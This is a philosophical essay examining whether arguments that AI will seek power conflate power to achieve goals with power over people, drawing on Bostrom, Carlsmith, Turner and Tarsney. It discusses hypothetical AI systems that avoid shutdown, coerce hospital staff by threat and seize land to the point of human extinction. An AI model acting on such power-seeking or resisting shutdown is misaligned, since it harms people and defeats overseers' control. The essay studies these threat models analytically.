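# Power over others and power to achieve goals in arguments about AI risk

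## What power means and where AI risk arguments use it

Power has two main senses in philosophy and social science. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. A swimmer who can cross a river has it, as does a company that can build a bridge. Power-over is an agent's ability to control or alter what another agent does, considers, believes or wants, as an employer can with staff or a kidnapper with a hostage. The two often occur together, but a castaway alone on an island may have plenty of power-to without having power over anyone.

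The distinction matters for a well-known argument about artificial intelligence. Its proponents hold that power helps with almost any goal, that capable AI systems will therefore try to get it, and that people could end up disempowered, meaning they lose the ability to determine what happens to them. The first claim is very plausible if power is the ability to bring about outcomes. But the worry is about power over people, or at least about people losing power of their own. It therefore helps to check which sense of power each step uses, and what the argument has to assume when the sense changes.

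### Two senses and their sources

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes is a classic source for both senses of power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a person's power as the "present means" to some future good, or to what looks like a good to that person, including strength, prudence and eloquence. The definition doesn't require a second person, although eloquence is of little use without an audience. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) draws on a modern version from the political theorist Peter Morriss, for whom power is the capacity "to effect outcomes". The word's history also supports this meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Hanna Pitkin's observation that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able".

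The best-known definition of power-over comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he wrote that A has power over B insofar as A can make B do something "that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where it normally goes straight ahead does have power over the drivers, because they turn when they otherwise would not have. Dahl restricted the term to relations among people and built a numerical measure on his definition. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) extends the idea to machines, using a mathematical version of Dahl's definition to measure an AI adviser's power.

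According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that defining power as mere ability, rather than as a relation among people, loses sight of conflict, which is what people care about most when they study power. Lukes later came to treat power as a capacity, so even he evidently did not find this argument decisive. But it helps explain why a political scientist and an engineer can mean quite different things by "power".

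The German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power is harder to classify. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone within a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry classifies this as power-over. Abizadeh argues that it is a separate notion, power-despite, which is the ability to bring about an outcome even if others resist, whether or not one controls their conduct. Weber's wording supports Abizadeh's reading, since a burglar who outruns a guard has carried out his will despite resistance even though the guard has not obeyed anyone. Weber himself found the concept very broad, because almost any personal quality or circumstance might let someone prevail. He also defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, the probability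 that a given group of people will obey a given command, which is much closer to what people mean by power over others.

Hobbes had approached power differently in the *Elements of Law* of 1640, eleven years before *Leviathan*. He begins with a list of abilities and acquired means, including knowledge, riches, friendship and positions of authority. He then observes that one man's power "resisteth and hindereth the effects of the power of another", and concludes that power is simply the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers destroy one another when opposed.

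Hobbes moves from ability to superiority with a factual claim that his argument needs and that he states explicitly, which is that people's powers get in each other's way. The claim is false of two farmers in separate valleys who each learn to grow more wheat, because neither hinders the other. Hobbes thought it was true of people in general, and perhaps he was right about seventeenth-century England.

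Others have also shifted from power to achieve goals to power over others without saying so. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, starts from Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects. To support it, he reports that Dennis Wrong surveyed the literature and arrived at nearly the same definition, the capacity of some persons to produce intended and foreseen effects "on others". Domhoff explains that Wrong added "intended and foreseen" to exclude lucky accidents, but he does not remark on "on others", which adds a second party to Russell's definition.

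### What the argument about AI claims

The AI argument starts from final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His examples were deliberately odd: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, and making as many paperclips as possible. He thought people could still predict some things about such agents, because agents with very different final goals may need the same means.

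According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations. He discussed five such values: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can't continue if somebody switches it off, and it can calculate them faster with twice the computers.

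Control over people is not among the five, and a system could pursue all of them on an empty planet. In Bostrom's most extreme example of resource acquisition, self-copying spacecraft spread through a universe that he assumes to be uninhabited. This would give the system enormous power-to without giving it power over anyone.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much more detailed version of the argument, with power at its centre, while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about what will happen by 2070:

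1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
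5. This will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

"Misaligned" here describes behaviour that designers did not intend and that arises from problems with a system's objectives rather than from incompetence. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and arrived at about 5 per cent for all of them together. A year later he raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent.

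Carlsmith words the fourth premise in two ways. In his abstract, which the list above follows, the systems seek "power over humans". The fuller version in his introduction leaves out "over humans" and has them seeking power "in unintended and high-impact ways", with a trillion dollars' worth of damage as the benchmark. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) takes the argument he criticizes from a 2025 restatement by Carlsmith, which still includes "over humans".

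Carlsmith supports the premise using a different sense of power, one that doesn't require a second party. He explains in a footnote that by power he means roughly whatever is useful, in a given environment, to many different agents with many different objectives. He then argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", which is reasonable given that meaning. He also suggests thinking of power as the size of an agent's option set, the outcomes it can bring about from its current position, since having more options makes it more likely that a good one is available. He adds that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking".

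Replacing "power" with "options" in the introduction's version of the premise gives a fair paraphrase, "Some misaligned systems will seek options in unintended and high-impact ways." The same replacement in the abstract's version gives "Some misaligned systems will seek options over humans," which doesn't make sense. The abstract's version includes a claim about power over humans that the argument from options does not support.

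Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. He grants that some misaligned power-seeking would not be particularly harmful, and he says that his abstractions might mislead in this part of the argument. Some of his examples of power-seeking involve an AI system getting more computing power or making backup copies of itself, while others involve it manipulating politics or getting people to do things for it. A reader who accepts the general claim with the backup copies in mind may end up accepting the claim about manipulation too.

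### The step that needs another premise

Two imaginary AIs may help to distinguish these senses of power. One learns to prove harder theorems than it could before, and the other gains sole control over a hospital's electricity. Both have become more powerful in the sense of power-to, because each can now do something it previously could not. But mathematicians can still prove everything they could prove last year, while the hospital's staff can now operate on patients only as long as the second AI doesn't cut the supply. If the staff cannot stop it from cutting the supply, it has power despite them. If it can get them to do things by threatening to cut the supply, it has power over them. It would lose most of its power over the staff if the hospital's engineers had a manual override, because it would no longer have sole control.

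Having such power is also different from seeking it. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the AI is not seeking power unless it tries to gain more control or to stop people from taking away the control it has.

Here, then, is the suspected slide:

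1. Power, the ability to bring about outcomes, is useful for most final goals.
2. So capable AI systems will seek power.
3. So capable AI systems will seek power over people.

The step from 2 to 3 needs a further premise, because someone thinking only of the theorem-prover could accept 1 and 2 without being committed to 3. If "power" means power over people throughout, 3 follows trivially from 2. But 1, which was true almost by definition, then becomes the substantive claim that controlling people helps with most goals, and that claim needs an argument.

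It is easy to find short statements of the argument that switch from one sense of power to the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) opens by reporting the view that AI agents will pursue "power over humanity" because power is useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney is summarising other people's views and has to be brief, but the summary uses a claim about power to achieve goals to support a claim about power over others.

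The step from 1 to 2 is also open to objection. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, that certain things would help agents reach their goals and that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the risk argument requires AI systems to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. This objection concerns how much power a system would seek and how far it would sacrifice its other values to get it, while the gap between 2 and 3 concerns which kind of power it would seek. Answering one does not necessarily answer the other, since a system could seek a vast amount of computing power without seeking power over anyone.

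Getting from 2 to 3 requires a premise about the circumstances AI systems will be in, specifically the role people will play in them. The literature contains several candidates, mostly in passing remarks.

One reason given for expecting AI systems to seek power over people is that people will get in their way. Hobbes made the same claim about people in 1640. Bostrom concludes that even a system built to calculate pi would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, and he notes that humans might be such threats. Carlsmith writes of agents in an "adversarial" relationship with humans who do not want them to succeed. He also cites a small piece of evidence about how agents respond to opposition. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks,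 the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. Carlsmith observes that the ramp was of no obvious direct use to the hiders. They took control of it because their opponents could use it. The experiment is decent evidence that agents in conflict learn to deprive each other of means, but it is no evidence that AI systems and people will be in conflict, because the designers made the two teams opponents by rewarding one for staying out of sight and the other for seeing it.

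Another candidate premise is that AI systems will want things that people have or need. Bostrom adds in his note that human beings, whether or not they are threats, "certainly constitute physical resources". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI systems that seek power on a large scale might come into conflict with humans as the two compete for resources and influence. How strongly this premise supports the case for AI risk depends on whether the power in question is rivalrous, meaning that one agent can gain it only if another loses some. Land in a crowded country is rivalrous in this sense, while skill at proving theorems is not.

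The most ordinary possible link between the two kinds of power is that getting people to do things is often an efficient way to achieve a goal. Bales and colleagues suggest that a theorem-proving AI could use money to pay for computing infrastructure or hire research assistants. Hiring people gets them to do what they would not otherwise have done, so by Dahl's test even this AI would gain a little power over people. That power is not very worrying, since the assistants can resign.

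These premises support different conclusions. An AI system could bypass the people in its way, or kill them, and neither would amount to controlling their conduct. Hobbes noted, in a passage on revenge, that there is no triumph over the dead. So the premises with the most frightening implications may establish power despite people, or outright disempowerment, without establishing 3 as written. The premise about efficiency does establish 3, and paying people wages is enough to make 3 true.

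Theorists of power dispute the claim that power over people is one kind of power-to. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't justify the step from 2 to 3, because an agent that seeks power-to need not seek power over people, just as a hungry person looking for food need not be looking for fish.

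## Whether power over people is a kind of power to act

Controlling somebody is one way of bringing something about, so power over people seems to be one kind of power-to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the feminist philosopher Amy Allen took this view in 1999 and Steven Lukes took it in 2005. They see power-over as the capacity to impose one's will on others, which makes it a derivative form of power-to. But Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that the two terms refer to fundamentally different concepts and that it is a mistake to fit both into one account.

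Whichever side is right, an agent can seek power-to without seeking power over people. The dispute is useful mainly because it produced finer distinctions, some of which matter a good deal in assessing what an AI system could do to people.

### One concept of power or several

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who uses rational choice theory to study power, separates "outcome power" from "social power". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definitions of both. Outcome power is "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes". Social power is the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors" in order to bring about outcomes. Anyone with social power therefore has some outcome power, but a person can have outcome power without social power, as a castaway who can light a fire does.

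Dowding's social power is narrower than power-over in one way, because it requires changing someone's incentives. A burglar who drugs a guard changes what the guard does but not the guard's incentives, so this would count only as outcome power. Social power is also surprisingly broad. A shop that cuts its prices changes its customers' incentives, and so it has social power over them. Dowding seems comfortable with that result, since he thinks actors are socially powerful because of the resources they bring to a bargain.

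Lukes and Haglund think he puts too much weight on deliberate action. Governments' chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses as usual, without trying to influence anybody. Similarly, if AI systems came to manage much of a country's investment, its government might set taxes to suit them even though none of the systems had tried to influence it.

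Other theorists doubt that power-to and power-over are separate. Theorists usually define power-over as a relation between people and power-to as a disposition that one person has. Pansardi (2011) argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that power-to also refers to social relations. A surgeon's power to operate, for example, depends on nurses, suppliers and a licensing board. Pansardi concludes that theorists can distinguish the two in analysis, but that both are aspects of a single concept of social power.

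In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss (2012) accepts that people depend on one another but thinks this is a substantive point, not a conceptual one. In his view, dependence is important in explaining how people come to have their abilities, but it doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. (Most people can eat dinner only because somebody else grows food, but the meaning of "eating" doesn't include farming.) Morriss also suggests that power-over needs a narrower definition and that theorists need a richer vocabulary for power in human interactions.

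Morriss's view seems to fit AI better than Pansardi's. Today's AI systems rely on people to build data centres, supply electricity and replace broken hardware. If a future system could do all of this for itself, its power would be less social in Pansardi's sense, because it would depend on fewer relations with people. But it could still do everything it did before, and people would have lost a means of stopping it. Anyone worried about such a system needs to describe its abilities separately from its dependence on people, and Morriss's terms allow this. Pansardi, however, meant her concept for human societies, where nobody comes close to being self-sufficient.

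The label "derivative" simplifies Allen's position, because she also distinguishes a third use, power-with, which is what people can do by acting together. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts her taxonomy and argues that theorists need power-over to understand how some groups dominate others, and power-to to understand how dominated people nevertheless resist. The uses are distinct because they serve different tasks, but they are facets of power that presuppose one another, not separate kinds of thing. In this literature, a gain in power-to is usually good, because the people gaining it had too little. People who warn about AI risk use much the same notion to describe what worries them.

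### Abizadeh's formula

Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, tries to fit most of these ideas into one formula. An agent's social power, he proposes, has this form:

*Within a structural context, an agent is able to bring about outcomes O, helped by agents X, even if agents Y resist.*

Either X or Y may be empty. Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to fix the heating. The outcome O is a warm building, X is the neighbours who agree to withhold their rent along with her, and Y is the landlord. The structural context includes the law that lets tenants withhold rent. If that law changed, she might lose her power even if she, her neighbours and the landlord stayed the same.

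The idea that power can involve help from others comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". Abizadeh distinguishes three ways of having power with others, or power-with: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. None of these has to be benign. A later paper, *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025), gives the example of three assassins pushing a car off a cliff with their victim in the boot. None is strong enough to do it alone, but any two are. Each has some power to kill the victim, in the form of power-with.

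Abizadeh thinks many theorists have concluded that all social power is power over others because they confuse power-over with power-despite, the ability to overcome resistance. They assume, with Weber, that having social power means having this ability, and they then treat overcoming people's resistance as the same as having power over them. Abizadeh rejects Weber's assumption because people can also get things done with others' help.

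The burglar who outruns a guard has power-despite without power-over. Abizadeh describes the opposite case, a prophet so charismatic that her admirers anticipate and serve her every wish because they enjoy it. She has a great deal of power over them but no resistance to overcome. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose work Dowding built on, held that an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. That is a reasonable measure of power-despite, but the prophet could score very low on it.

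In *Partners and Patients*, a reply to Abizadeh, Kolodny (2023) objects that the formula makes all agential power social. If both X and Y can be empty, a man alone in his kitchen who can boil an egg fits the formula, because he has the capacity to effect an outcome with the help of nobody and despite the resistance of nobody. But his ability to boil an egg is a poor example of social power.

Abizadeh could reply that the structural context makes the man's power social. In the later paper, Abizadeh remarks that in a social context even the power to lift boulders depends on other people not being disposed to prevent it, which may depend on who owns the boulders. This is true, but it defends the result Kolodny objects to instead of avoiding it. If a shared background of property law is enough, then nearly everything that anyone in a society can do is social power, and the word "social" no longer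 distinguishes much.

Kolodny's alternative keeps the assistants but replaces the resisters with patients. It defines an agent's social power as the capacity to effect O with the assistance of X, "thereby affecting patients Y". A patient is anyone affected, whether or not they resist or even know what is happening. Presumably there must be at least one patient, or the problem of the man with the egg would return. The change matters when the people affected never get as far as resisting.

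### Four cases involving AI

The table fills in the formula for four things an AI system might do. The last column lists people whom Kolodny's version would include and Abizadeh's would not. The third case uses the AI with sole control of a hospital's electricity.

| What the AI does | Outcome | Who assists | Who resists | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves a theorem | A correct proof | The people who keep its computers running | Nobody | Hardly anybody |
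| Earns money from willing customers | A larger bank balance | Customers and banks | Perhaps competitors | Competitors' staff |
| Extracts compliance by threat | Hospital staff hand over medical records | The staff, under duress | The same staff | Patients |
| Takes land or energy that people need and cannot defend | Solar panels on farmland | Nobody | Farmers, without success | Everyone who eats what the farms grow |

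The theorem is the harmless case. The AI has power-to and a little power-with. The formula is useful here mainly for identifying who could withdraw their help.

Earning money is mostly power-with, because it depends on customers who want what the AI is selling. On Dowding's definition it is also social power, since a good offer changes people's incentives. So Dowding's category is a poor guide to which AI systems to worry about, because it would include any that ran a successful shop. But Abizadeh holds that power-with and power-over can each ground the other, and money is an obvious way for this to happen. An AI that has earned enough from willing customers can pay people to guard its servers.

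In the hospital case, the outcome the AI wants is something that people do. The formula has no separate place for power-over and doesn't need one, because power over people is the power an agent has when O is another agent's conduct. This supports Allen's and Lukes's view that power-over derives from power-to. The case also shows a limit of threats. The staff appear in two columns because the AI needs the people it is coercing. If they all refuse, it can cut off the electricity, but it still won't have the records.

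The AI that takes the farmland needs nothing from the farmers, so it doesn't have to threaten them, persuade them or get them to obey. If they block the road, it can go round them. It has power-despite without controlling anyone's conduct. If the AI took enough land, people would starve, and if it took all the land, perhaps nobody would survive. An AI system could therefore cause human extinction as a side effect without ever having power over anyone.

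The case assumes that nobody assists the AI, which is a strong assumption. At present people make solar panels, install them and connect them to the grid. An AI could take farmland without anyone's help only if machines already did all of that, and it might need plenty of power over people to create such an economy. The case therefore shows that the final, fatal step doesn't require power-over, but not that an AI could reach that step without it.

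Causing people to do something they would not otherwise have done is not always an exercise of power over them, though it could look like one by the letter of Dahl's definition. In an example from Abizadeh, a would-be leader orders people to march, and they loudly refuse. She has caused the refusal, but she has not exercised power in getting them to refuse, because she did not want them to. Similarly, the AI causes the farmers to block roads and eventually leave, but it isn't trying to get them to do anything. It would have taken the land whether they left or stayed.

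The lack of control doesn't make the deaths a mere accident either. Abizadeh allows that agents can exercise power in producing effects they never intended. He imagines a devout tyrant whose only aim is to follow his religious adviser's instructions. The tyrant doesn't care what happens to his subjects, though their well-being depends entirely on what he does. Abizadeh thinks the tyrant exercises immense power in producing these effects on his subjects, provided that he favours his own actions having their effects and that this helps explain why he acts. An AI that wanted electricity and was indifferent to farmers would be a fairly close parallel, if an AI can favour things at all.

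Not everyone would call the farmland case power. Michel Foucault distinguished power, which people exercise over free subjects who could act in several ways, from "capacity", which they exercise over things. Ayala (2026), in *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, quotes him as saying that if one person became another's thing, an object of unlimited violence, "there would be no power relations". On this view, the worst outcome in the AI risk literature would fall outside the study of power. Ayala notes an objection by Éric Alliez and Maurizio Lazzarato, which seems right, that insisting on freedom leaves out colonization and gender domination, where the people subjected may have very little freedom. Even under Foucault's definition, people are not necessarily safe from an AI that has no power relation with them.

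### Whether an AI system can hold power

So far we have treated the AI as the one with power. Many theorists would reject this, or at least want an argument for it. Dahl confined power to relations among people. Dowding attributes it to agents and thinks it is a mistake to say that social structures have it. Abizadeh limits the kind of power he studies to intentional agents, whose actions respond to mental states that represent the world. He sets aside what he calls "entity power", the causal powers that metaphysicians attribute even to things without intentions, such as acid's power to dissolve metal.

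If AI systems are not intentional agents, then on Abizadeh's account they have only entity power, and any power of the other kind belongs to the people who build and run them. The farmland case would be no less dangerous, because a flood can also take land that people need, and drown them, without being an agent. An AI could change its plans when people build a barrier, which a flood cannot do. This affects how hard the AI would be to stop, but one can describe the difference without deciding whether the AI has mental states.

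Some recent writers would extend the vocabulary of power to machines. Ayala argues that excluding non-humans from power relations is itself an exercise of power, and compares it to speciesism. Critics of speciesism accept that humans differ from other animals but deny that the difference justifies putting humans above the rest. Ayala thinks that Foucault made a similar unjustified step when he reserved power for relations between people. Ayala also argues that generative AI resists its users, because it generates outputs that exceed what they asked for. This is weak evidence of resistance, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, since a faulty printer also produces unwanted pages.

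*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven*, takes the term "power-seeking" from the literature on AI risk and applies it to relations between humans and non-humans, using today's chatbots as its example. It follows the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that things as well as people can "authorize, allow, afford, encourage", and adds that things can also seek power. The article defines seeking power as pursuing greater abilities, or greater authority or control over others. This definition covers both senses of power, so a chatbot could count as power-seeking because it seeks more computing power or because it seeks control over its users, and a reader can't tell which from the term alone.

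Latour's favourite example, the speed bump, suggests a better way to decide who has the power, which is to ask whose wishes the outcome would follow. A speed bump gets drivers to slow down when they otherwise would not, much as Dahl's policeman gets them to turn. But the council would remove the bump if it wanted faster traffic, and the bump has no wishes for the traffic to follow. Abizadeh uses a test of this kind for agents' power in general, asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it.

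Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI to set prices. If the managers can get different prices by asking for them, they still have the power to set prices, even if they understand little about how the system works. They have lost that power if the AI would keep to its own prices whatever they told it. This is true whether the AI has gained the power or "gained" is the wrong word for something without wishes. But if the AI's prices would change whenever its objective changed, it behaves very much like something that has the power, and the managers would be wise to treat it that way.

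An AI might reach this position without defying anybody. Abizadeh describes a mafia boss who is only a figurehead. He can't punish his henchmen, and they know it, but they carry out what they take to be his wishes because the gang needs some way to coordinate and he will do as well as anyone. An AI system could have similar power in a company whose departments all planned around its recommendations. Any one department could ignore the system, but each would have a reason not to as long as the others followed it.

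It may also be a mistake to look for a single holder of power. Timaite and Castelle dispute the assumption that an AI agent's agency is purely a property of the individual system. Abizadeh's formula can accommodate much of this point, since it already includes the agents who help and the structure in which they act. For example, a pricing system can set prices only because somebody gave it access to the tills and somebody else keeps the servers running.

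Who holds the power may also depend on why one is asking. Abizadeh takes from Morriss the idea that people use the concept of power for several purposes, including working out how to achieve their aims and deciding whom to hold responsible. Someone who wants the supermarket to lower its prices needs to know whether to talk to the managers or change the system's objective. Someone assigning blame for the prices may have good reason to name the managers in either case, because they chose to install the system and give it control of the tills.

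## What has been proved about why agents with many goals want power

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with very different goals would all want power. Their proofs are about the power to achieve goals, and their models either leave out other people or treat them as part of the agent's surroundings. The proofs therefore bear on whether capable AI systems would seek power, but leave open whether they would seek power over others. Even on the first question, the proofs establish less than the informal arguments suggest.

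### An average over possible goals

Most of this work builds on a measure of power that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action in that state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The agent tries to maximize its reward over time, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

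An observer may not know which reward function the agent has. Turner and colleagues therefore work out the best total that the agent could get from a state under each possible reward function, and average these totals over a probability distribution. With two corrections, this gives their definition of the power of a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, V(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ because the total would otherwise tend to grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

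Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with some doors, each leading to a room that it can never leave. The rooms' rewards are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent will walk into the best room and stay there, which earns it γ/(1 − γ) times that room's reward. The fraction in the formula cancels this factor, so the agent's power in the corridor is the average reward of the best room. That average is 1/2 with one door, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. With *n* doors it is *n*/(*n* + 1), because the chance that all *n* rewards fall below a number *x* between 0 and 1 is *x*ⁿ.

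The agent with more doors does better on average, even though its goal is unspecified. But the gains shrink quickly. The second door adds 1/6 to the average reward, the third adds 1/12, and the hundredth adds about 1/10,000. This is partly because the example caps rewards at 1. Still, the argument about AI risk depends on agents going to great lengths to get more options when they already have many, and the measure doesn't guarantee that they would.

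The measure also depends on the probability distribution. If an observer is certain that the agent gets a reward only for being switched off, then by the formula no state has more power than being switched off. Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking a reward function, reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the reassigned versions favour each action. For example, if an agent can end up in three states, one of which is being switched off, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the other states has it in the remaining four, so the agent does best by staying on in two-thirds of the cases.

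Their theorems generalize this. Roughly, if an agent's options after one action include a relabelled copy of its options after another, then the first action is best for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. They apply a result of this kind to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different situations. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, though most of them look nothing like its real scoring system.

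Even in this model, a position that offers more options is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Their measure of power is an average, so a position can score higher because it is very valuable for a few goals, even if other positions are better for most goals. The theorems also assume agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, which no real system does, although the researchers expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

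### What a random agent would choose

Tarsney wanted a result that relied on fewer assumptions about what agents want and what situations they face. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses, at others chance decides with fixed probabilities, and the tree has a finite number of possible outcomes, at least three. Each strategy amounts to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The set of lotteries available to an agent from its position in the tree is a precise version of an option set.

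Tarsney then imagines a "random agent" that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it picks the lottery with the highest average utility. Its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. First, the distribution is impartial between outcomes, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change how likely the assignment is. Second, it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. Third, it gives zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally, since they effectively have no goals. If two options tie, the agent picks between them at random.

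Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking positions by power is weakly convergent if a random agent, given two ranked positions, is at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. He proves results about four such rankings.

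| Ranking | What makes one position more powerful than another | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers every lottery that the other does, with some room around each in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once someone has relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
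| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once someone has relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

A train ticket valid to either Paris or Rome offers everything that a ticket valid only to Rome does, plus the option of Paris. A traveller going to Paris will prefer the first ticket, a traveller going to Rome won't mind which she has, and nobody has a reason to prefer the second. So a random traveller is more likely to pick the first ticket, but isn't certain to.

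Interiority is more demanding. When it holds, an agent in the stronger position can take whatever lottery it would pick from the weaker one and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent with any preferences gains from this, so the convergence is absolute. Tarsney suggests that getting more money, energy or computing power might have this effect. An agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

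Real choices rarely meet either condition, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney's permuted rankings allow for this by treating positions as equally powerful if they differ only in which outcomes they involve. Under these rankings, a ticket to either Paris or Rome gives more power than a ticket to Vienna, because it offers two destinations instead of one.

But this broader version of inclusion is only weakly convergent. Tarsney shows why with three outcomes, A, B and C. The first option is a lottery that gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second option lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the first option's lottery into one of the second option's lotteries, so the second option counts as more powerful. Yet agents who prefer A to B will take the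 first option, agents who prefer B to A will take the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery helps only agents who would have taken the second option anyway.

Permuted interiority excludes cases like this one and restores the strict tendency. The choice still isn't certain, because some agents want exactly what the weaker position offers, as when a traveller who loves Vienna takes the ticket to Vienna.

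These rankings cover several items on Bostrom's list of things that many agents would pursue. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which describes how things go without it. An agent that survives can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can get others as well. Free information can't reduce an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less confident about resources, because supposing that they help with every possible end takes a good deal of idealization.

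### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney's rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked, and he proves that no better ranking could order every pair. His proof uses a choice between excluding one outcome and boosting one.

Suppose a company will post an employee to one of three offices and lets her choose between a veto and a request. With the veto, she rules out one office and the company picks between the other two with equal chances. With the request, the office she asks for has a 3/5 chance and each of the others has a 1/5 chance.

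An employee who would be happy in two of the offices and miserable in the third has utilities of 1, 1 and 0. The veto is worth 1 to her, because she can rule out the bad office. The request is worth 3/5 + 1/5, or 4/5. An employee who wants one particular office has utilities of 1, 0 and 0. The veto is worth 1/2 to her, and the request is worth 3/5. The table adds a third possibility, in which she chooses her office.

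| Employee's utilities | Veto | Request | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1 |

Nearly all random agents will take the veto if nearly all are easy to please, like the first employee, and the request if nearly all are hard to please, like the second. Both populations can meet Tarsney's three conditions, which don't settle how easily an agent is pleased. So whichever way somebody ranks the veto and the request, some population mostly chooses the lower-ranked one. Therefore, no complete ranking of positions by power is even weakly convergent.

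Anyone can still produce a complete ranking by giving each position a score. One score that Tarsney considers is the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability that the agent can give that set. The veto scores higher on this measure, by 11/16 to 13/20. It also scores higher on Turner and colleagues' measure, by 5/8 to 3/5, if utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. But whatever these scores are, nearly all agents in a hard-to-please population would take the request, and Turner and colleagues' formula would rank the request higher if it were given that population's utilities. The formula can rank every position because its user has to supply information about what agents want. Instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to make such information unnecessary.

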